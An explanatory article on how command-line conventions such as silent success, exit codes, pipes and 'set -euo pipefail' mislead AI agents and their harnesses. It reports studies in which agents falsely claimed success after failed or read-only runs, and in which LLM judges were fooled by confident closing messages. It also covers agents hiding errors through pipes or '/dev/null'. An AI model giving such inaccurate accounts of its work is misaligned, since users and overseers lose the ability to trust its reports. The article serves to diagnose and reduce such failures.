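# How old command-line conventions mislead AI agents

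## How a command reports back, and to whom

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer as well as write text. It does much of this through the command line, an interface where a person types a program's name, adds some options and presses Return. The main conventions of the command line took shape at Bell Labs around 1970, with the Unix operating system. Linux and macOS still follow them, and Windows has its own command line with somewhat different conventions. Agents use the command line to copy files, install packages, run tests and restart servers. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a terminal suits a language model because it returns text, the form the model works in.

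Many programs put very little information in their text output. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled run in which a migration script dropped a database and returned the code for success. The agent then reported that the rows were still present.

### From the model to the program

Take a small job. A user asks an agent to back up some spreadsheets to an external disk before editing them, and the model produces this line:

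`tar -cf /mnt/backup/reports.tar *.csv`

The program `tar` packs files into a single archive. The option `-cf` creates an archive with the name that follows, and `*.csv` stands for every file in the current folder whose name ends in `.csv`.

The model can only emit a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Another program, called the harness, carries out the request. Anthropic's developer guide *Bash tool* says, "Claude doesn't run commands itself." Well-known harnesses include Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

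*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle in OpenAI's harness, Codex. Codex assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the local environment and the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, Codex executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one request. The cycle stops when the model sends a message to the user instead of another call. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and no step in the cycle checks such a message against the files on disk.

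A harness usually runs programs through a shell, which interprets command lines and starts other programs. According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, a reference page for Gemini CLI, the harness passes the line to PowerShell on Windows and to bash, a common Unix shell, everywhere else. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024), a Unix shell first splits the line into words and operators, then parses them into commands, expands each word, sets up any redirection of input and output, starts the program, and optionally waits for it to end.

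Expansion is the step that most often surprises newcomers. The shell replaces `*.csv` with the names of matching files before `tar` starts, so `tar` receives `april.csv` and `may.csv` instead of the pattern. If the pattern matches forty files when the user meant two, `tar` can't detect the mistake because it receives only the forty names. The model's record contains the pattern but not the names.

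The running program is a process. Ke (2026), whose *Quine* design runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process, counts five channels between a process and the outside. The two that lead in are the arguments, which are the expanded words of the line, and standard input, a stream that the program can read while it runs. For a person at a terminal, standard input is the keyboard. Our `tar` command does not read standard input, but a program that stops to confirm something does. Most harnesses close standard input when there is no terminal, so such a program reaches the end of the input instead of receiving an answer.

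A process also inherits a working directory, the folder from which the system resolves any path that does not start at the root. Here the working directory decides which spreadsheets go into the archive. Harnesses handle it differently. Codex sends the model the current directory as a line of text at the start, and its shell tool accepts a directory with each call. The sample code in Anthropic's developer guide keeps one bash process alive, so a change of directory lasts until the next change. Claude Code starts a separate process for every command. According to Anthropic's reference for it, a change of directory carries over only if the command ran in the foreground, returned zero and ended inside the permitted folders, and it never carries over in a subagent.

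The command `cd build && make` enters a folder and compiles the program there. If the compilation fails, the sample session stays in `build`, but Claude Code runs the next command from the old directory, even though the model wrote the same line in both cases. Anthropic evidently knows about this hazard, because when Claude Code moves a slow command to the background, it adds a notice that any change of directory inside that command did not take effect. According to the reference, the notice is there "so Claude doesn't act on a directory change that didn't happen".

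### What comes back

A command reports back through three channels. Standard output carries its results. Standard error carries errors and warnings, and Unix keeps the two separate so that a user who sends the results to a file still sees the errors and warnings on the screen. The exit status is a number, from 0 to 255 on Unix, that the process returns to the program that started it.

By convention, an exit status of zero means success and any other value means some kind of failure. POSIX is stricter for some utilities. Where it describes status 0 as "Successful completion", The Open Group defines this to mean that the utility completed all its required actions. This guarantee applies only to the standard utilities, and much of what agents run (`git`, `docker`, `npm`, even `tar`) is outside the standard and follows it by custom. It also covers only the actions required by the utility's arguments,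 which may not be the actions the caller wanted.

A non-zero status carries even less information. Unless a utility's description adds detail, the standard doesn't specify the state of the file system after an error, and it prescribes no format for most error messages. A caller that gets a 2 from a command learns that something went wrong, but has to read free text to find out what, and check the disk to see what the command left there.

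The harness then turns these three channels into text for the model, and can lose much of the information in the process. Gemini CLI returns the command, directory, standard output, standard error and exit code as separate labelled fields, and Google tells users to check the last two to see whether a command worked. The sample code in Anthropic's guide merges standard output and standard error and returns only the combined text. Suppose a model using that code runs `test -d /mnt/backup` to check whether the backup folder exists. The command prints nothing and reports the result only through its exit code, so the model receives an empty string whether or not the folder exists. Anthropic advises developers in the guide to flag failed calls as errors, but the sample code never collects the exit code they would need to do so.

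Shortening long output can also remove the result. The guide's example keeps the first hundred lines and adds a note that it cut the rest, but compilers and test suites tend to print their overall result at the end.

### The person at the terminal and the author of the script

These conventions made sense for the people who built Unix, who were programmers and used it interactively all day. At a terminal, the line just typed is still on the screen. Output appears while the program runs, a question stays visible until somebody answers it, and when the job ends the shell prints a fresh prompt, often with the name of the current directory in it. Even if a command prints nothing, the user can see what was run and that it has finished.

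The exit status serves the author of a script. A script is a file of commands that runs with nobody watching, so its author needs a signal that a program can test. The shell operator `&&`, for instance, runs the second command only if the first returned zero. POSIX advises that applications test for success rather than for a particular error number, and it warns against interactive features in scripts meant to run in the background. These conventions assume the author has read the manual for each command, tried the script out, and can correct it after a bad run.

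Yang and colleagues argue that silence and the numeric exit status both "assume a person who watches the program". That seems right for silence, but the exit status was also made for unattended use, and it assumes a person who studied the program beforehand.

An agent composes its command on the spot, as a person at a terminal does, but without a screen to watch. With Anthropic's bash tool, the model receives nothing until the harness returns the finished result. The agent knows the command largely from training, much as a script author knows it from the manual, but the installed version may differ and nobody has tested that exact line on that machine.

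*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that applies control theory to agents, describes how an agent's context changes with the equation *c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). The context *c*, which is all the text the model has to go on, depends at each step on the previous context, the action *a* and the observation *o* that came back. The file system is not a term in the equation, so the model learns what happens on disk only through *o*. If *o* is empty, the next context is the old one plus the model's own command, and the agent then works from a record of what it asked for. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat such prior knowledge as a hypothesis and probe the environment with lightweight checks before any consequential step.

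An agent can run `ls` to list a folder or `pwd` to print the working directory whenever it likes, and competent agents often do. But each check is another tool call, which takes time and tokens, and the agent must first have a reason to doubt its record. In 52,953 shell calls from three months of sessions by six developers, Yang and colleagues counted 2,910 commands whose only purpose was to check whether some process was still alive, which a person would have done by glancing at the screen.

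### One backup, four endings

When `tar` succeeds, it packs the spreadsheets, prints nothing and returns zero. The same command can fail in several ways, which leave the agent in very different situations.

If the folder `/mnt/backup` does not exist, `tar` prints that it cannot open the archive, returns a non-zero status and writes nothing. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls this a clean failure because the action does not take effect, and the agent learns that it didn't and can create the folder or ask the user. An error message alone does not make a failure clean. If the disk fills up halfway through, `tar` also prints an error and returns a non-zero status, but it leaves a broken archive behind. An agent that reads only "failed" may later mistake that file for a backup.

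Or suppose the folder exists but nobody has plugged in the external disk. On Linux, an external disk appears as a folder, and that folder can remain, empty, when the disk is absent. The command then writes the archive to the same internal drive as the originals, so the archive won't help if that drive fails. All three outgoing channels carry the same output as in a successful run. This is a silent failure, meaning that the command did not have its intended effect and gave no sign of it.

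Suppose the user has defined an alias, a shorthand that the shell substitutes for a command name, so that `tar` always runs with the option `-w` and asks for confirmation for each file. Claude Code applies the user's aliases to the commands it runs. With its input closed, `tar -w` reaches the end of the input without reading a yes, so it skips every file and returns zero. Yang and colleagues recorded this result in their tests and call it a false return, meaning that the exit status is zero although the program did not perform the requested action.

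Althoubi reserves "silent failure" for an action that hits the wrong target. A wider sense that also includes a command that quietly does nothing fits shell work better, since the agent can't tell that anything went wrong in either case. The distinction still matters for repairing the tools. A more accurate exit status would expose the skipped files, but it wouldn't help with the missing disk, because there `tar` did exactly what the command specified.

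Althoubi's experiment on code edits is the clearest evidence of how much depends on the form of a command and how little on the skill behind it. He took 640 edits to 224 Python files, determined the correct result of each in advance, and then applied the same intended changes in different formats after making small changes to the files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace were never silently applied in the wrong place; if the text did not match, they failed and reported it. Edits that gave line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of the files when the text had shifted by a single line.

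The errors so far occur between the process and the harness's record of it. A false success occurs one step later, in what the agent tells its user. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines it as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the system. If the agent said "I've backed up your spreadsheets" after either of the last two endings, that would be a false success. The same claim would also be false after the clean failure, if the agent ignored the error message, so a false success can occur without a misleading command.

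Advani's figures support this. He examined 1,730 failed runs by eight model families on simulated customer-service tasks, where agents use purpose-built tools rather than Unix commands. He classed 36% of them as false successes, in which the agent claimed to have succeeded. Command-line conventions are evidently not the only cause of overclaiming, so better commands would not eliminate it. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state of the system independently. The low telecom rate suggests that independent checking may reduce false successes, though Advani notes that one such setting is too few to prove the cause.

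## What it means when a command prints nothing

When `rm old.log` succeeds at a Unix prompt, it deletes the file and prints nothing. Most basic commands that change something, including `cp`, `mkdir` and `chmod`, behave the same way, so newcomers have to learn that no output means the command worked.

### Where the silence comes from

The programmer Eric Raymond stated the convention as the "Rule of Silence" in *The Art of Unix Programming* (2003): "When a program has nothing surprising to say, it should say nothing." The practice was about thirty years old by then. The first Unix users worked at slow printing terminals, which typed every line onto paper, so each unneeded line wasted their time.

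Raymond thinks the rule has outlived those machines for good reasons. One, which he gives in a later chapter of *The Art of Unix Programming*, is that programs that "babble" tend to work badly with other programs. Unix users often join commands with a pipe, written `|`, which feeds the output of one program into the next. Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs had made the same point in 1978, in a passage that the encyclopedia article *Unix philosophy* quotes: "Don't clutter output with extraneous information."

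The command `grep -l TODO *.py | wc -l` counts the Python files that contain the word TODO. `grep` prints the name of each matching file, and `wc` counts the lines. If `grep` printed "no matches found" into the pipe, the count for a project with no TODOs would be 1 instead of 0.

This argument works well for `grep`, whose output is data. It is much weaker for `rm` or `cp`, which have no data to pass on and whose output hardly anyone pipes. These commands could also print a confirmation to standard error, which an ordinary pipe does not carry.

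Raymond's list of rules also includes a Rule of Repair, under which programs that must fail should "fail noisily and as soon as possible". The Rule of Silence depends on it, because silence is evidence of success when every failing program reports its failure. If some programs fail quietly, silence is much weaker evidence, and you can't tell from the empty output whether the program is one of them.

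Human users have complained about this for decades. In a February 1989 Usenet discussion, Patrick Curran argued that Unix would be taken seriously sooner if its programs had clearer messages and built-in help. Shein (1989), in *friendly messages*, replied that terseness was "a productivity decision", because one command's output should be useful as another's input.

Prasad, Firshman and colleagues mostly agree with Curran in *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, an open-source guide to writing command-line programs. They accept that silence suits scripts, but point out that it can make a command look broken to a person; `cp`, for instance, prints nothing even during a long copy. They recommend brief output on success, with a `-q` option for anyone who wants quiet. They are firmer about changes of state: "If you change state, tell the user." They reason that users need to keep their mental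 picture of the system current, especially when the result differs from what they literally asked for. They cite `git push` as a good example because it uploads work to a shared repository and prints the new state of the remote branch.

That reason applies at least as well to an agent. But the guide puts humans first and suggests that a program detect a human reader by checking whether its output goes to a terminal. Many harnesses capture output through a pipe instead, so a program that applies this check will treat the agent as a script and may leave out the confirmation the agent needs.

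### Several meanings for one empty result

A command that prints nothing has often succeeded, as when `rm old.log` deletes the file. But the `-f` option suppresses errors about missing files, so `rm -f old.log` prints nothing and returns zero whether it deleted the file or never found it. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a leaked key in `credentials.json`, and the agent mistypes the name and runs `rm -f credentails.json`. The key is still on the disk, but the output and exit status are the same as if the command had deleted it.

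Text edits have the same problem. On Linux, `sed -i 's/timeout=30/timeout=60/' app.conf` changes the timeout in a file from 30 to 60. If the file has spaces around the equals sign, `sed` finds nothing to replace, prints nothing and returns zero, and the timeout is still 30. Programs can report such cases. For example, `git commit` prints a message when there is nothing to commit.

The command `find photos -name '*.jpg' -delete` prints nothing whether it deletes matching files or finds none. Because `-name` is case-sensitive, the command won't delete photos whose names end in `.JPG`. An agent that sees only the empty output can't tell whether any files were deleted.

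Sometimes the command did print something, but the output went elsewhere. With `npm run build > build.log 2>&1`, both output streams go to a file that the agent can still read. With `grep -r api_key /srv/app 2>/dev/null`, error messages go to `/dev/null`, which discards them. If the agent lacks permission to read that folder, it gets the same empty output as if the folder contained no keys, so a security check can appear to pass when `grep` searched nothing. The exit status would differ between the two cases, but the agent sees it only if the harness returns it.

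A command may also print nothing because the program is still running. In `python3 server.py > server.log 2>&1 &`, the final `&` tells the shell to start the program without waiting for it. The shell immediately returns an exit status of zero, which applies only to the launch. If the server later crashes because another program is using its port, the error message goes to `server.log`. This case probably explains many of the process checks that the *RECEIPT* study counted.

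The harness can lose the output. The blog post *The Silent Data Loss Bug in Agent Shell Tooling* describes a harness that found the end of each command's output by looking for a marker line. When the output did not end with a line break, its last line ended up on the same line as the marker, and the harness discarded the whole line. A command such as `printf "%s" "$FEATURE_FLAG"`, which should have returned `true`, returned nothing, and an agent could conclude that the feature was off.

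In a 2026 bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Agent terminal runs commands but shows no output*, an agent ran `echo test`, which only prints a word, and received an empty string, exit code 0 and a running time of 0 milliseconds. According to a reply in the thread, the usual cause is that the project folder has moved or no longer exists, and the terminal tool returns "fake results" instead of an error. The agent saw output again after the user set up the workspace again and told it which directory to use. That fits the explanation, though several things had changed at once.

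*Unix Was a Love Letter to Agents* takes the opposing view that Unix suits agents unusually well. It argues that language models learned from decades of Unix manuals and books, and so resemble the knowledgeable power users the system was built for. This is probably right about the commands themselves, since any capable model knows that `rm` is silent on success. But an agent can't learn from the manual whether `credentails.json` exists on this disk. If anything, an agent that knows the convention well has more reason to interpret silence as success.

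### What the harness puts in the empty space

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a harness for software engineering on the premise that language models are a new kind of user and need their own interface. They observed that the plain Linux shell gives no feedback after an invalid edit, so their editor showed the model the updated file after each change. When a command printed nothing, the harness sent the model the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output".

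GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, solved 18% of 300 test problems with the whole interface and 11% with a plain shell. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested the editor, the search commands, the file viewer and the handling of history separately, but not this sentence, so its share of the gain is unknown.

The wording is also too strong. According to the project's documentation (Princeton NLP, *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*), the harness sends the sentence whenever the output is empty. If a model ran `test -d /mnt/backup` and the folder was missing, it would therefore read that its command "ran successfully".

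Several newer harnesses also check the exit status. *terminal_tool.rs*, the source file for the Zed code editor's agent terminal, has different messages for an empty result after a success, a failure, a timeout, an unexpected end and a stop by the user. OpenAI's Codex CLI puts the exit code and running time before the output, as the code change *shell_command returns freeform output (#6860)* shows. However, OpenAI's sample code for developers who build their own shell tool adds a line only after a failure.

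Smaller projects have made other choices. In Open Agent Loops, a library for building agents, *formatShellResult* replaces empty output with "(no output)" and shows the exit code only if it isn't zero. According to atloop's tool description, the model should ignore the exit code and treat empty standard error as success.

The table compares the replies to two commands that print nothing. The first returns 0, and the second returns 1 because the folder is missing.

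| Harness or sample code | `rm -f old.log` | `test -d /mnt/backup` |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (2024) | "Your command ran successfully…" | The same sentence |
| Anthropic, sample code | Empty string | Empty string |
| OpenAI, sample code | Empty string | "Command failed with exit code 1." |
| Codex CLI | Exit code 0 and running time | Exit code 1 and running time |
| Google, Gemini CLI | Exit code 0 in its own field | Exit code 1 in its own field |
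| Zed | "Command executed successfully." | A message that the command failed with exit code 1 |
| Open Agent Loops | "(no output)" | Exit code 1 |
| atloop | Marked as a success | Marked as a success |

In three of the eight rows, the model gets the same reply to both commands. The atloop rule can also err in the other direction by counting a successful `git push` as a failure, because the command prints its ordinary report on standard error.

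Zed's message is more accurate than SWE-agent's, but it would sound just as positive in the case of the misspelled `credentails.json`. "Exit code: 0" and "(no output)" seem safer, since they report only what the harness observed. The running time in Codex is a simple extra clue. If a test suite that normally takes two minutes ends silently after 0.1 seconds, it probably didn't run. According to Google, Gemini CLI also returns the process numbers of any background programs, so an agent that started a server can at least tell which process to look for.

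### From an empty result to a false claim

Misreading a command's silence does the most harm when the agent then tells its user the job is finished. Advani, whose customer-service figures appeared earlier, also measured false claims of success on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in email, shopping, payment and music apps. His study covers much more than silent commands and doesn't separate out the calls that returned nothing, so his figures can't show how often silence causes a false claim.

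AppWorld makes the claim easy to check. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and automated tests then examine the state of the apps. Advani excluded runs that ended without a report, as well as two of the four agent designs, which always wrote "success" and so gave no useful self-assessment. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had written "success".

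The share falls to about 49% if failures also include another 1,042 runs in which the same two designs stopped without any report. For someone deciding whether to believe an agent, the share of success reports that were false is more useful. By the counts in Advani's appendix, these agents reported success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false.

All of the models tested are behind today's best, though, and their rates of false success vary too much for a single figure to describe agents in general. In the AppWorld runs, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, the share of false success ranged from 67% to 89%. In the customer-service runs, which used newer models, it ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model was trained to reason at length before answering, but Advani found that its reasoning tended to explain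 why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False success also made up a larger share of failures on easy AppWorld tasks (88% at the lowest difficulty, 70% at the highest). Typically, the agent read data repeatedly, changed nothing and declared the task complete.

A common safeguard is to have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five such judges on the customer-service runs with five prompts, and in some tests gave them the full task specification. No combination scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges gave credit for confident closing messages, whatever had happened. AppWorld transcripts contain no closing messages, but the judges did no better there, because they treated long sequences of calls as a sign of completed work. Advani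 also used a prompt to tell the judges that calls which only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change, but the best score was still 0.54.

Like the agent, a judge in this position has only the record of the work, not access to the system. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of runs with known outcomes did much better. When each method could flag a tenth of the customer-service runs for review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should look at. Where the stakes are high, he recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system.

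## Exit status and the ways it misleads

When a command prints nothing, its exit status is the next best evidence of what happened. But an agent that treats zero as success and everything else as failure will misjudge several common commands. The status can also mislead when the tool returns one that doesn't match what it did, or when the shell replaces the tool's status with another. Even when the status is correct, the harness or the model may ignore it.

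### What the numbers mean

`grep`, which searches files for text, returns 0 if it finds a matching line, 1 if it finds none and 2 if an error occurs, according to the manual for GNU `grep`, the usual version on Linux. If a user asks an agent to confirm that an old password no longer appears in a project, the user hopes for a 1. With the option `-q`, which suppresses output, `grep` returns 0 once it finds a match even if an error also occurred, so a 0 doesn't prove that it could read every file.

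`diff`, which compares files, follows the same pattern. GNU's *Invoking diff* gives 0 for no differences, 1 for some differences and 2 for trouble.

The Windows program `robocopy`, which copies folders, departs further from the convention. In Microsoft's table of its return codes, 1 means it copied all the files, and 0 means it copied none because the destination already had them. The codes are sums in which 1 stands for copied files, 2 for extra files at the destination and 4 for mismatched files, so 3 means it copied some files and found some extra ones. A code of 8 or more means at least one file failed to copy.

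| Program | Returns 0 | Returns 1 | Returns after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` | Found a match | Found no match | 2 |
| `diff` | Files are the same | Files differ | 2 |
| `robocopy` | Nothing to copy | Copied all files | 8 or more |

Many other programs use 1 for every kind of failure. Agent-First CLI's *Semantic Exit Codes*, a guide for people who write command-line tools, says that `npm install` returns 1 if a package doesn't exist, if two versions conflict and if the package registry is unreachable. An agent should correct the name in the first case and wait in the last, but it can't distinguish them by exit code. People also confuse these codes easily. The guide itself first states that `grep` returns 1 for a missing file, then gives the correct value, 2, in the next paragraph.

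All these numbers are accurate, and a caller who knows the tool can use them. Other tools return a status that is wrong. *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work*, by the agent framework developer ConnectOnion, describes four agent jobs that ran in sequence overnight. The first reached its step limit, printed "Task incomplete" and returned zero, so the shell started the other three on unfinished work. The `tar -w` command that skipped every file in the earlier backup example has the same fault. If a tool fails without setting a failure status, neither the shell nor the harness can recover one.

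### How the shell drops a status

A command line can contain several commands, but it returns only one exit status. In `npm test; git status`, the semicolon makes the shell run the second command even if the first fails, so the line returns the exit status of `git status`, which is almost always zero. Agents have a reason to write such lines, because running two commands in one tool call saves a round trip to the model.

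People add `|| true` to the end of a command to hide its failure. The operator `||` runs the next command only if the previous one failed, and `true` does nothing and returns zero. This is reasonable after a `grep` that may find nothing, but it also hides the exit status of 2 that `grep` returns when it can't read a file.

Pipes are the most common way to lose a status by accident. As GNU's *Pipelines* explains, a pipeline in bash normally returns the exit status of its last command. Suppose an agent has changed some billing code and runs the tests, but wants only the end of a long report:

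`pytest 2>&1 | tail -n 5`

In `pytest 2>&1 | tail -n 5`, the shell starts both programs and connects them with a pipe. `pytest` runs 212 tests, three of which fail, then prints its report and returns 1. The `2>&1` sends any error messages through the same pipe. `tail` reads everything, prints the last five lines and returns 0 because it ran without error. The shell waits for both programs and returns the 0 from `tail`, which the harness passes to the model.

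In this case the last line of the `pytest` report still gives the number of failures, so a model that reads it will notice them. But in `pytest 2>&1 | tail -n 5 && git push`, whether the shell runs `git push` depends only on the exit status, so it would push the broken code.

Other filters are worse. With `head -n 5`, the model gets the version numbers at the top of the report and an exit status of 0. `grep FAILED` reverses the expected status. The pipeline returns 0 if some tests failed, because `grep` found the word, and 1 if they all passed.

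A filter can also remove the error completely. CLI Agent Spec's *Exit Code Masking in Shell Pipelines* describes an agent that pipes a program's JSON list of users into `jq` to extract the user IDs. The service refuses the request because the agent has made too many, so the program prints a JSON error and returns 1. `jq` finds no users in the error, prints nothing and returns zero, and the agent concludes that no users exist. This does happen with the common filter `.data[]?.id`, which makes `jq` ignore missing data, but the exact filter in the example, `.data[].id`, would make `jq` fail with its own error.

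These problems affect people too. Atlassian's support article *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* is for people whose build server marked a build as successful even though a command in a pipe had failed.

### What happened when agents piped their tests

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in a controlled experiment on outdated lines in the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session. One such file, from a Python project called pyflow, contained an instruction to run `pytest tests/ifds`, but the developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026. The researchers put small bugs into the project and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, to fix them.

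Because the folder was gone, `pytest` ran no tests and returned an error status. The agent made at least one such call in 64 of 80 runs. Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors, because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. This never happened in the 40 runs where the file gave the correct folder.

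However, the agents still fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, the same number as with the correct instruction, though Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run (7.8 instead of 5.8). The harm was small probably because the message about the missing folder usually still reached the agent despite the pipe, so the agent could read that no tests had run and look for the right folder. Haiku made this harder by sending error messages to `/dev/null` in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path.

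These were easy bugs, and both models came from one company, so the result is weak evidence about harder work. But it suggests that a lost status is most dangerous when the output text is lost too, or when another program acts on the status without reading the text. Yang and colleagues found more cases when they replayed commands from public agent runs with the input closed. Of 41 commands that returned zero, six had printed a failure that a pipe kept out of the exit status.

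### How often agents filter their output

The best available count of this habit comes from matt.sh's *agent-shell*, which analysed one developer's history of Claude sessions containing roughly 197,000 shell commands. Of these, 123,637 (62.8%) piped their output into a filter such as `grep`, `head` or `tail`. Only 4,301 saved the output to a file that the agent later read in full.

The developer's main complaint is wasted time. An agent runs a 20-minute test suite and keeps only the lines that match a guessed pattern. If the pattern misses the failure, the agent runs the suite again with another pattern. The logs contain 541 episodes in which the agent made at least two narrow attempts before reading the full text, and another 2,701 in which it made at least three and never read the full text. The longest of the 541 took 342 attempts on a single target.

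These figures come from one person's projects, were sorted by that person's own rules, and appear in an article that promotes a tool for saving command output. They also don't count lost exit statuses. Many of the pipes were harmless, such as the 9,497 that sent `grep` output to `head` to shorten search results, where there is seldom a failure to hide. The 3,864 commands that piped `uv` into `tail` are more worrying, because `uv` runs Python programs and installs packages, and either can fail. matt.sh also claims that agents add `2>&1` to everything they run, but gives no count.

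A second developer, okuvshynov (2026), describes the same habit in *Using Claude Code, May 2026*. Claude Code would pipe a long job through `tail -n 20`, which hid all progress until the job finished and forced a rerun if something interesting had happened near the start.

### Does "set -euo pipefail" fix it?

The standard advice for shell scripts is to put `set -euo pipefail` at the top. The `-e` option makes the shell stop when a command fails, and `-u` makes it treat an undefined variable as an error. With `pipefail`, a pipeline returns the status of the last command that failed, or zero if they all succeeded.

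With `pipefail` set, the test run above correctly returns 1, because `pytest` returns 1 even though `tail` returns 0. The option dates from a 1998 version of the Korn shell, and bash has had it since version 3.0. The 2024 POSIX standard includes it, after the working group accepted a proposal by Weeks in *Add set -o pipefail*, so CLI Agent Spec's warning that it is not part of POSIX is out of date. Some installed versions of `dash`, the basic shell on Debian and Ubuntu, still reject it.

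The `-e` option is much less reliable. Scripts often run a command just to test a condition, as in `if grep -q error log.txt`, and the shell must not stop when the test fails. So it ignores failures in an `if` condition and in any command before `&&` or `||`. The resulting rules are "extremely convoluted", according to the `set -e` page on Greg's Wiki, a well-known bash reference.

The exemption also covers everything inside a function, a named group of commands. The blogger smoser (2023) wrote a function that creates a disk volume and then prints a confirmation. When the function is called on its own under `set -e`, a lack of space stops the script. But when smoser called it with `||` to handle a possible failure, the shell ignored `-e` inside the function. The script printed "error: out of space", then "Created myvg/mylv1", did the same for a second volume, and ended with "Success" and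 status 0.

A production script at the trading firm Jane Street failed in a similar way, although it began with `set -euo pipefail`. According to Jane Street's *When Bash Scripts Bite*, the script fetched a list of valid users and wrote it to a file for the company's mail servers, with a line of this form:

`echo "($(ldap-query-for-valid-users))" > "/tmp/all-users.sexp"`

A script used `echo` to print the results of a query for valid users inside brackets. The shell runs the query first and inserts its output into the `echo` command. One day the query failed, but `echo` printed an empty pair of brackets and returned zero. Only the status of `echo` counted, so the script sent the mail servers an empty list of users. An assignment such as `users=$(ldap-query-for-valid-users)` would have stopped the script, because a plain assignment takes the status of the query. Adding `local` in front, which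 is normal inside a function, hides the failure again.

The same settings also stop correct scripts. The command from the previous section, `grep -l TODO *.py | wc -l`, counts the Python files containing the word TODO. In a project with no TODOs, it correctly prints 0. But `grep` returns 1 because it found no match, `pipefail` makes that the status of the pipeline, and `-e` ends the script. Reading a line from a file with `read` can have the same effect. *BashFAQ/105/Answers* on Greg's Wiki explains that `read` returns a failure if the file lacks a final line break, even though it has read the text correctly.

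Filters that stop early also cause false alarms. `head -n 1` exits after printing one line. If the program before it is still writing, the system sends that program a signal called SIGPIPE, which normally ends it. A program ended by a signal gets a status of 128 plus the signal's number, as Square's *Command Line Observability with Semantic Exit Codes* notes. SIGPIPE is number 13, so the status is 141. Under `pipefail`, a command like `git log | head -n 1` can therefore return 141 after printing the right line.

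Whether `head` causes the first program in a pipeline to fail depends on how much that program outputs. A short output fits into the pipe's buffer, so the program finishes before `head` closes the pipe. A script can therefore work for months in a small project and then start to fail as the project grows. `tail` doesn't cause this problem, because it has to read to the end.

Experienced users disagree about whether to use `set -e`. On Greg's Wiki, two contributors advise against it and recommend explicit checks, while a third thinks it is useful enough to keep despite its pitfalls.

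Agents mostly send single-line commands, for which `pipefail` matters more than `-e`. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses could switch it on, though they didn't test this. They add that it would not help when the agent hides the error, but it seems it would still help when the agent sends the message to `/dev/null`, because the status would be non-zero even though the reason was gone. False alarms are a larger problem. With `pipefail`, `grep | head`, one of the most common patterns in the matt.sh logs, can return 1 when there are no matches and 141 when there are very many.

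It seems safer for the agent to keep the run and the shortening apart:

`pytest > test.log 2>&1; echo "exit $?"; tail -n 20 test.log`

`$?` holds the status of the previous command, and `echo` prints it before the shell replaces it. The full line still returns the status of `tail`, but the agent can read the tests' status in the output. If twenty lines aren't enough, it can read more of `test.log` without rerunning the tests.

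### The same problem on Windows

In `cmd.exe`, the older Windows command line, the variable `%ERRORLEVEL%` holds the status of the last program. `cmd.exe` fills in the variable when it reads a line, before it runs anything on that line. This can mislead agents, which often put several commands on one line. For example, `robocopy src dst & echo %ERRORLEVEL%` prints the status of whatever ran before `robocopy`.

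Microsoft's *ErrorLevel equivalent* (2006) describes two PowerShell variables. `$?` is true if the last operation succeeded and false otherwise. `$LASTEXITCODE` holds the exit status of the last separate program, such as `git` or `robocopy`. PowerShell's own commands don't update it, so if `git` succeeds and `Remove-Item` then fails to delete a file, `$LASTEXITCODE` is still 0 from `git`. When `robocopy` copies files successfully, it returns 1, so PowerShell sets `$?` to false.

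PowerShell divides errors into two kinds. A terminating error stops the command and sometimes the whole script. After a non-terminating error, PowerShell prints a message and carries on. Microsoft's *Managing non-terminating errors*, written while PowerShell was still called Monad, warns that most errors in a working script are likely to be non-terminating. If an agent runs `Remove-Item old.log; Write-Host "Deleted"` and the file doesn't exist, PowerShell prints an error and then prints "Deleted". `$?` is then true because `Write-Host` succeeded.

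A failure in a separate program has even less effect. According to the help page *about error handling*, a non-zero status sets `$?` to false, but by default it creates no PowerShell error and doesn't trigger a `catch` block, the part of a script that handles errors. If an agent wraps `git clone` in `try` and `catch`, as it would in most programming languages, the `catch` block won't run by default when the clone fails.

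Since version 7.4, a PowerShell script can stop when a native command returns a nonzero status if it sets `$PSNativeCommandUseErrorActionPreference` to true and `$ErrorActionPreference` to `Stop`. This works much like `set -e` and has the same weakness. In a bug report that Lightrun reproduces, a user of a 7.4 preview complained that every successful `robocopy` now raised an error because the program had returned 1.

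The accepted workaround is to switch the setting off around `robocopy` and check the exit status explicitly. *Stop a script when an error occurs in PowerShell* gives code that does this and raises an error if the status is greater than 8. But Microsoft's table also counts 8 as a failure, described as "Several files didn't copy", so the code would miss it. A model that has learned from such examples may well repeat the mistake.

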